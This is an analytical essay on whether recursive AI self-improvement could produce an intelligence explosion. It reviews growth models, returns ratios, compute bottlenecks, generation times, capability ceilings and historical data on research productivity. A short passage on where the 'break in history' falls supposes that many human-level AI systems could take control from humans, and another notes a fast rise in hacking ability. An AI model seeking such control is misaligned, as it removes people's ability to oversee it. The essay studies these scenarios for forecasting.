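These problems affect the weak version less because it concerns what AI systems can do, however that is measured. But Thorstad's observation still matters in practice. If every noticeable gain at, say, breaking into computer systems takes ten times the computing power, and the supply of chips is fixed, then each gain requires software that is ten times more efficient. A short burst of self-improvement might not deliver many such gains.

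### Many copies of a human-level system

One way to avoid the problem of measuring intelligence is to measure intellectual work instead. Once an AI system can do the job of a competent researcher, doubling the available computing power makes it possible to run two of them, as does software that halves the computing power each one needs. Research can then speed up without any individual system becoming more intelligent. The same commenter on the summary argued that if AI research lowers the price of a researcher-year fast enough, effective research could grow hyperbolically, and intelligence might then rise rapidly by any measure. The commenter agreed that this doesn't show that machines would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. But machines that did orders of magnitude more intellectual work than all humans together would have much of the same practical significance.

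The poor returns that Thorstad finds in chess and weather prediction are no objection here, since a second copy needs only as much computing power as the first. A better objection is that copies of one system share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may achieve less than a thousand people with different training and ideas. The copies may also duplicate one another's work. But a laboratory hiring a thousand more people has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, whereas every copy is as good as the original and can specialise afterwards.

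Ord calls this kind of growth a labour explosion, to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. He suggests that it may be a lower bound on what would happen, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited labour would be enough for every purpose. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may stall on tasks without such a check. *Can Intelligence Explode?* similarly separates speed from intelligence. Accelerating computation is a speed explosion by definition, but whether anyone would perceive an intelligence explosion, and who, depends on what has sped up.

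Thorstad can accept most of this without changing his conclusion. His argument is about growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents, and he says explicitly that advantages such as better memory or faster learning are compatible with falling research productivity. The argument from copies supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but it supports the strong version only if the extra labour produces sustained growth in intelligence.

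The ability to copy an AI also weakens an objection that the AI researcher François Chollet raised in 2017. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its environment, so a mind can't become vastly more capable just by redesigning itself. He was criticising the idea of a "seed AI", a system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving that sets off an explosion by designing better AIs. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), largely accepts his description of the idea but recasts the question as how a system's power scales with more resources and further optimisation. On that framing, a poor environment is one more bottleneck. It is a serious one for a lone program rewriting its own code, but much less so for thousands of copies with access to an AI laboratory's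 data, computers and staff.

### Where the break in history falls

Another commenter asked why growth has to be sustained, since a few days of explosion might be enough for a singularity. A defender of the paper replied that brief acceleration would produce something like the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The defender added that one or a few sudden leaps could cause such a break without sustained growth, but that anyone who relied on them would be abandoning recursive self-improvement, the traditional basis of the hypothesis. The commenter held that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate, regardless of how much growth follows.

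Thorstad's definition of the break is closer to the commenter's than this exchange suggests. He defines it as the point after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents, without specifying a multiple of human intelligence. The multiples come from writers such as Chalmers, Loosemore and Goertzel, who were considering machines far beyond the human level. If systems with a smaller lead over humans, or a very large number of human-level systems, could take control from them, the break could come without the growth that Thorstad finds implausible. Thorstad replies that someone would have to show that such systems could do this, and he thinks existing arguments for catastrophe have not yet shown it.

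## Growth models: when feedback outruns diminishing returns

Self-improvement slows down as research gets harder and speeds up as AI systems supply more research effort. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that includes both effects. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth in which ideas get harder to find.

### Jones's research equation

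The equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers. δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity, which changes the speed of growth but not the shape of the curve.

λ (lambda) is at most 1 and represents duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many make progress only 41% faster, because some of them work on the same problems or spend their time coordinating, and doubling the pace takes four times as many people.

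β (beta) is greater than 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers would raise A by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, their percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data taken from the web, and finding the right balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Nobody can make either discovery again.

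If the number of researchers never changes and A starts at 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + βδL^λ t)^(1/β).

With β = 0.5, A grows as the square of a linear function of time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 17, the third 24 and the fourth 34. Ten doublings, which multiply A by 1,024, take about 75 years. The percentage growth rate falls toward zero, but A keeps rising and eventually passes any finite level.

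Growth can stay exponential if the number of researchers keeps increasing. A constant percentage growth rate requires L^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as L. If λ/β is 1.2 and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, technology grows by about 6% a year. As Ord explains, Jones thought something like this had happened in economic history, with better technology allowing the population to grow exponentially and the growing population keeping technology growing exponentially.

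### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each is as good as a human researcher. Let C be the computing power available to them, which stays fixed, and let A be the efficiency of the software, measured by how many AI researchers each unit of computing power can run. The research workforce is then

L = C·A.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

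A now appears twice on the right-hand side, because better software both enlarges the workforce and uses up easy ideas. Each doubling of A multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^λ through the larger workforce and divides it by 2^β because further research is harder. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ is greater than β, doublings get shorter, the exponent 1+λ−β is above 1, and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, doublings get longer for ever, although more gradually than they would with a fixed human workforce. The threshold is usually written as a returns ratio,

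r = λ/β,

so that feedback outruns diminishing returns when r is above 1.

Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. The exponent and the ratio cross 1 at the same point but otherwise usually differ, so values of r from different authors aren't directly comparable. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.

If research effort grows exponentially, the ratio r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past human research before AI takes over the work, provided that AI systems doing the research would face the same difficulties.

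### A worked example

In every row of the table, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Only λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, varies between rows. A thousandfold rise here means ten doublings, and a millionfold rise means twenty.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Rise in A after 3 years | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
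| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 68 times | 40 months | 41 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 9.4 times | 90 months | 134 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 8 times | 120 months | 240 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 7 times | 167 months | 502 months |

Research gets harder at the same rate in all four rows, and in the first row A still heads for infinity in month 41. So evidence of diminishing returns doesn't by itself show that progress will slow, and it certainly doesn't show that progress will stop. Stopping requires a plateau, and Jones's equation has none. To get one, a modeller has to add something to the equation. Ord gives the standard example, the equation for logistic growth:

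dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

When A is far below K, the second term is tiny and growth looks exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth ends. If K were 30, A would never rise a thousandfold, however favourable the initial returns. The value of r and the height of the plateau therefore have to be estimated separately.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes A will really become infinite. Their defenders claim that a hyperbola might fit part of the path better than an exponential. That part could last only briefly and still cover a very large range of capability, since a hyperbola rises most near the end.

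You can't infer much about the speed of growth from whether it is explosive, as the two middle rows and the last one show. At r = 1.2, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, but A takes seven and a half years to rise a thousandfold and almost fifteen to become infinite. The tenth doubling still takes more than six months. At r = 0.8, growth is not explosive, yet A rises a thousandfold in fourteen years. After three years, the two cases differ by about a third, which would be hard to detect in any real measure of software.

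The length of the first doubling can matter more than r. If that doubling took one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long, and even the slowest case would produce a thousandfold rise in fourteen months. A fast start can therefore make the weak version of the singularity hypothesis true even with r below 1. The strong version needs growth to keep accelerating across several orders of magnitude, so in this model it needs r to stay above 1.

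The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is still 2, but each doubling takes only 13% less time.

All of this assumes that progress depends on a fixed power of A. Ord shows that other assumptions give other curves. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another, then

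dA/dt = kA log A.

Growth is then faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks this is a narrow possibility in continuous models like these, because a small amount of duplication or growing difficulty would rule it out.

### Models of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's paper on AI research automation, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this reasoning to an explosion in which computing power stays fixed and only software improves. It begins with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems.

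If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the third takes eighteen, which four systems write in four and a half months. Each doubling is slower than the one before, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. The times for all the doublings add up to eight months, so the model reaches infinity at that point. The dividing line between a fizzle and an explosion is a doubling in the number of papers, because the workforce also doubles each time. The returns ratio, r, is about 0.63 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

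Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson expect a jump in speed before r matters. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. They estimate that the chips needed to train such a system in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. If each copy matched a top human researcher, the research workforce would grow enormously as soon as AI could do the whole job. They roughly estimate that the efficiency of AI software, which they think was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

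That jump could be much smaller at first. The earliest systems able to replace a human researcher might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson reply that falling costs would soon make up the difference. This initial inefficiency affects when fast progress begins, but not the value of r.

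To show what r does after the jump, they assume the first doubling takes one month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The next thirtyfold would take more than three and a half years. At r = 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit within three months, so in practice r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

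It is a close call whether the thirtyfold fizzle would make the weak version true. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare it to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they were writing, which combined better software, better chips and higher spending. By that comparison, software alone would only maintain the old pace. But chips would probably keep improving and spending would probably keep rising, so total progress would be faster than before, and it would occur in systems already able to replace human researchers. Because of those systems' abilities, Eth and Davidson consider such a pace more worrying than the same pace with the AI of 2025.

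Growth would stay exactly exponential only if r equaled 1, which seems an unlikely coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might bring it about anyway by putting up obstacles when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the Covid pandemic. Steady exponential growth could also be a deliberate policy goal.

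Davidson and Houlden extended this approach to ask how large an explosion would be. Their model mixes human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as the software becomes more efficient. Their estimate of a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into a short period reflects uncertainty about several quantities, including how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They based that limit on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency might rise beyond that of the human brain. The 20% is hard to treat as more than a rough guide, because one of them later agreed, in an online discussion of the paper, that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions.

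Another model, by Davidson and colleagues (2026), treats AI as one sector of an economy whose parts feed back into one another. According to Tadepalli, it also includes the gradual automation of tasks, to examine how much the speed of automation matters. The economy-wide loop allows chips and factories to improve too, which the software-only models exclude.

### What A measures

In most of these models, A is efficiency, so a value of r above 1 shows only that the amount of AI labour would accelerate, which is Ord's labour explosion and not an intelligence explosion. The strong version needs the further claim that the extra labour makes individual systems far more intelligent, which the equation does not include.

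Eth and Davidson try to include better abilities by converting them into efficiency. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the total cognitive output of AI as much as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it assumes that there is always an exchange rate between ability and number of copies. They think new abilities have mattered more than efficiency in making AI useful, so this exchange rate is an important part of the model, and nobody has measured it well.

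Kirk-Giannini and Davidson make a similar assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They start from the same kind of research equation and look for the conditions that would produce strong growth. By default, they assume that the number of AI researchers rises in direct proportion to effective computing power (physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency). They also assume that these researchers resemble human ones in the respects that matter to the equation, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate for both. On those assumptions, the condition for accelerating growth is again that r exceeds 1.

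Critics doubt the direct proportion because copies of one system share its blind spots. Kirk-Giannini is confident that the proportion roughly holds for AI systems as flexible as human researchers.

A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let the useful workforce grow as effective computing power raised to some power γ (gamma), where direct proportion means γ = 1:

L = (C·A)^γ.

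The exponent on A then becomes 1+γλ−β, and growth accelerates only if γ × r is above 1. If r is 2, γ must exceed 0.5, which means each doubling of effective computing power must add more than about 41% to the useful workforce. If r is 1.2, γ must exceed 0.83, and each doubling must add more than about 78%. Kirk-Giannini's critics would therefore have to show a severe loss from copying to rule out acceleration if r is high, but a modest loss would be enough if r is only slightly above 1.

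### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli rejects the idea that enough copies can always make up for lower ability. He points out that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and it would be just as implausible for a large number of mediocre AI systems to outdo Radford.

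He therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Humans do the remaining tasks. A research project needs all its tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

An explosion then requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency: λη/β > 1

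capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Here λ and β mean the same as before. When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks only humans can do falls by μ (mu) percent. σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If η is 1, the efficiency ratio is λ/β, the threshold in the earlier models.

Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, but the project is still limited by how fast humans finish the others. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each. In the long run, the smaller of the two ratios determines whether growth accelerates.

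AI never takes over every task in this model, because the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. An explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. Eth and Davidson instead start from complete automation. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition.

Tadepalli used data on recent AI progress to run simulations across the range of uncertainty in each input, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of cases, so it was usually the tighter constraint. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

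The 49% is best read as a sign of how little the data settle, because it assumes that the relationships in the model stay constant however far technology advances and leaves out any shortage of computing power for training new systems or running experiments. Tadepalli defines an explosion as growth that keeps accelerating in the long run, so the other 51% includes cases in which AI progress speeds up greatly for a while and then slows, which may be all the weak version requires.

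## Growth models: bottlenecks, time per cycle and ceilings

A returns ratio r above 1 makes growth accelerate only if nothing else limits the feedback. AI labour may run short of other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. Each round of improvement may take some minimum time. Capability may have a ceiling. Jones's equation includes none of these limits. Any of them could undermine the strong version of the singularity hypothesis, and some could undermine the weak version too.

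### Speeding up only part of the work

In Thorstad's example of a tenfold limit, engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process. If they make that part s times faster, the time for the whole falls from 1 to

0.1 + 0.9/s.

At s = 10 the whole process runs 5.3 times faster, and at s = 100 it runs 9.2 times faster.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build the same arithmetic into a feedback loop. They suppose that software has two components, that AI can improve only one of them, and that the computing costs of the two add up:

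1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Here A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the component AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the component it can. As A₂ rises, the second component accounts for less of the total cost, so improving it further raises A by less. Progress may accelerate for a while, but it then stalls unless AI starts improving the other component too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

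The spurt can be very small. In the earlier example with r = 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5), efficiency rises a thousandfold in 40 months. Suppose that AI can't improve a component that accounts for a tenth of the computation at the start. The percentage growth rate of efficiency then peaks at only about 20% above its starting rate, when efficiency has risen 2.5-fold. After 33 months, efficiency has risen fivefold instead of 25-fold, and it never rises tenfold.

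This rules out the strong version unless AI learns to improve the second component. For the weak version, the starting pace matters more. Without any acceleration, the starting growth rate would have produced a 4.2-fold rise in 33 months, only slightly less than the fivefold rise with acceleration. But if a sudden supply of AI researchers made everything twelve times faster from the start, the same fivefold rise would take less than three months.

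Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and computing power as possible slow components. Human labour would run short if AI lacked the "taste" to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Computing power is needed to run AI researchers, test ideas and train new systems. Some of these shortages might be temporary, since a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips and data. But this economic loop is slower than the software loop, so it contributes more to growth over many years than to a short burst.

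Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how strong the whole loop is today, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, though it has been rising. A loop below the threshold still speeds up research, but it can't sustain acceleration by itself.

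### Trading labour for computing power

The tenfold limit assumes that more work on the fast part can't make up for the slow part. AI research is more flexible than that, because a laboratory that can't run more experiments can choose them more carefully or run smaller ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at scale, however much thought went into it.

Economists describe this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more labour per unit of computing power. At σ = 0, it has to use the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them in a standard formula:

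F = [w E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is total research effort, E is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and w is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = E^w L^(1−w). With equal weights (w = 0.5) and both inputs starting at 1, a 1% increase in either input initially raises research effort by half a percent. The table shows the effect of a large increase in labour with computing power held fixed.

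| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

A thousandfold rise in labour therefore doubles research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiplies it by 266 at an elasticity of 2.

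Whitfill and Wu work out when software would improve explosively if AI could fully replace human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−w), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

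An elasticity below 1 means growth eventually slows, but the table shows the slowdown may come almost immediately or very late. At 0.9, research effort can still increase by a factor of hundreds, which leaves room for the weak version and perhaps for several orders of magnitude of progress. At 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles research effort, which counts against both versions. *Rebooting the Singularity* claims that objections to the hypothesis are significantly less compelling against its weak version, but a bottleneck this severe is an exception.

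The estimates don't settle which case applies. Whitfill and Wu get an elasticity of 2.58 when they measure the second input as raw computing power, and about zero when they measure it as the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its leading models.

The second measure is less favourable because better algorithms don't increase it. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also raise the standard for a frontier experiment. A laboratory can avoid this limit if small experiments predict the results of large ones. If it can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If AI were much better at it, the shortage of experiments would matter less than their second estimate implies.

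### Tasks that only humans can do

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help with tasks that AI can't do at all. Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion, that efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, come from two limits on research output. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent researchers. Let α (alpha) be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Output can't exceed either of these:

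total labour: L + X

human bottleneck: L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ applies to substitution between research tasks, not between labour and computing power. The second limit is the output possible if AI labour were unlimited and humans did only the tasks that AI can't do.

If AI can do 90% of tasks and tasks can't substitute for one another (σ = 0), human researchers can put ten times as much effort into the remaining tenth, so output rises at most tenfold. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold. With the same σ, if AI can do only half the tasks, the limit is about sixfold.

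Suppose that AI can do half the tasks and supplies fifty researchers' worth of labour for every human. Total labour would allow 51 times the human-only output, but the tasks that only humans can do would limit it to about six times. Making AI a thousand times cheaper to run would not change that limit. If AI then learned to do 90% of the tasks, the limit would rise to about 370 times, and the supply of AI labour would become the tighter constraint, so output couldn't exceed 51 times the human-only level until efficiency improved.

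Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how the human share of the work shrinks. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He estimates from human completion times on 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans.

His central estimates are 3.45 for the capability ratio and 1.07 for the efficiency ratio, both above the threshold of 1. At these values, doubling cumulative research effort raises the human bottleneck about elevenfold but makes AI only about 2.1 times more efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed. Both 95% intervals include values below 1 (0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency), so either condition could fail.

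The capability estimate is probably the shakier one, despite its apparent margin of safety. It measures how hard a task is for AI by how long the task takes a person. But deciding which experiment to run next may take a researcher only an hour, and AI might still do it badly long after it could write a week's worth of code. METR's tasks also take people at most about 16 hours, so Tadepalli has to assume that longer tasks follow the same pattern.

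His model could overstate or understate the likelihood of an explosion. It does not include a shortage of computing power for experiments, so the low elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could prevent an explosion that his conditions allow. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of an explosion.

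A ratio below 1 counts against the strong version, but it counts against the weak version only if the limits are already low when the burst begins. For example, if AI could do half the tasks and no task could substitute for another, research output could at most double.

### The time each round takes

In Jones's equation, feedback is continuous, so any gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, feedback comes in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

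Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability. Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

In words, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their gains must have no finite total. Before the series ends, only finitely many rounds have taken place, each with a finite gain, so capability is still finite. If all the rounds fit before some date and their total gain has no upper limit, capability passes every finite level by that date.

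Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. It can fail even if the rounds become arbitrarily short. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and the nth 12/n. A thousand rounds take seven and a half years, and a million take more than fourteen. The total has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.

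Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes time proportional to 1/n, capability A stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes time proportional to 1/n^1.01, A becomes infinite at a finite date, even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

Replacing continuous growth with discrete steps can therefore change the kind of growth an equation gives. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² to A, the values begin 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A then grows faster than any exponential but is finite every year.

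In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve goes to infinity) is a narrow exception. Ord concludes that it becomes the default once rounds take time. It occurs whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to A and the time per round can't shrink towards zero fast enough.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But an unchanged model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

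In Solomonoff's speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the series ends at four years. A minimum generation time changes this. The table compares the explosion, with and without a three-month minimum per doubling, to steady progress at one doubling every two years.

| Time from the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | A doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
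| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 years | no value | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 years | no value | 8,192 | 8 |

From the fourth doubling onwards, computing speed in the middle case grows exponentially, rising sixteenfold a year. The minimum prevents a literal singularity, but speed still rises a thousandfold in five years and three months, whereas steady progress would take twenty years. Thorstad's definition of the strong version permits exponential growth, so a minimum of this length does not rule out either version.

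A longer minimum or smaller gains would make more difference. If each three-month round raised A by 10% instead of doubling it, A would grow by 46% a year. Steady doubling every two years already gives 41%, so self-improvement would hardly change the pace, and neither version of the hypothesis would be true.

Ord's theorem also limits what early measurements can establish. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite, but a modeller using Jones's equation might take the first three months for the start of a hyperbola. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the entire future course of the feedback, which can't be determined from a few years of data. Ord regards a value of r above 1 over some period as limited evidence for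 an explosion. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

### Where capability might level off

Capability would stop rising if it reached a ceiling. Ord lists several places where one might lie:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game with the odds stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
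- A given amount of matter and energy may support only so much intelligence. The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best software that could run on the same chips.
- Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
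- The AI that starts the process may have limitations of its own that stop progress even earlier.

Ord lists reasons to doubt the common assumption that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself and produce something all-knowing or perfectly rational. An explosion might end well below those limits, and explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels. Getting past the limits of silicon or neural networks might require inventing something to replace them, which could take a long time even for machines. Progress could also stop far from any optimum if a system became so large or complicated that further changes did as much harm as good.

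A ceiling starts to slow growth before capability reaches it. Suppose the ceiling is 100 times the starting level and, as in the logistic equation, multiplies the growth rate by (1 − A/100). In the earlier example with r = 2, the percentage growth rate peaks when A has risen 33-fold. With r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5), it peaks when A has risen only ninefold. So even a distant ceiling can end the acceleration early if r is barely above 1. That is a serious problem for the strong version, but a ninefold rise could still be enough for the weak one if it happened quickly.

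Parts of an AI system can have their own ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, engineers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, and making a kernel faster is one of these. Reports that AI has sped up kernels are therefore good evidence that the feedback exists, but not of how far it can go.

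Ord combines the minimum generation time and the ceiling to describe growth in four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each generation still raises capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

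In the Solomonoff example with a three-month minimum, growth is faster than exponential until the doubling time reaches that minimum. After that, growth is exponential, and each tenfold rise takes ten months. The strong version needs this fast exponential phase to last for several tenfold rises. The weak version could come true much earlier, since speed rises sixteenfold between the end of the second year and the end of the fourth. If the ceiling were so low that capability levelled off before the doubling time reached its minimum, the fast exponential phase would never occur, but capability could still rise a lot in a short time.

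Abilities may also have different ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback to continue. If a shortage of data held back the broad ones, AI could become extraordinarily good at improving software without becoming much better at running a company, for example.

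Such a lopsided acceleration would not satisfy the strong version, which is about general intelligence. It could satisfy the weak version, depending on which abilities improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect it could extend to other work whose results are easy to check, including coding and much of mathematics. Someone breaking into a computer system also usually knows whether an attempt has worked, so a narrow acceleration could still quickly produce a dangerous ability.

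## Historical data on how fast research gets harder

Researchers estimate the returns ratio r from past human research by dividing the number of times a technology's performance doubled by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. Growth accelerates when r is above 1.

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). The four economists asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. For each field, they calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of effective researchers, and they found it falling almost everywhere they looked. They estimated the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of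 college, so spending on equipment also raises the count.

### Moore's law

Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort at about 40 chip firms and equipment makers rose eighteenfold. Thorstad cites this rise as evidence against Bostrom.

The same figures imply an r of about 5.2, far above the threshold. At one doubling every two years, the transistor count doubled 21.5 times in forty-three years, while the eighteenfold rise in effort amounts to 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives r. Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, at 0.2 for chips and set λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, at 1, which gives a similar r of 5.

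Computer chips, the example sceptics cite most often, are a case where returns to research diminish unusually slowly. Research productivity in chips still fell fast because firms kept expanding their research, which used up the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was growing quickly enough to make this expansion worthwhile.

The value of r depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures, and the table shows some of them converted into values of r.

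| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of effort | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| All spending by specialist chip firms, with conglomerates counted at a discount | 26-fold | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 8.4 | 2.5 |

Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its research effort grew far more than the industry's. Using only Intel's research effort halves r, but r is still well above 1.

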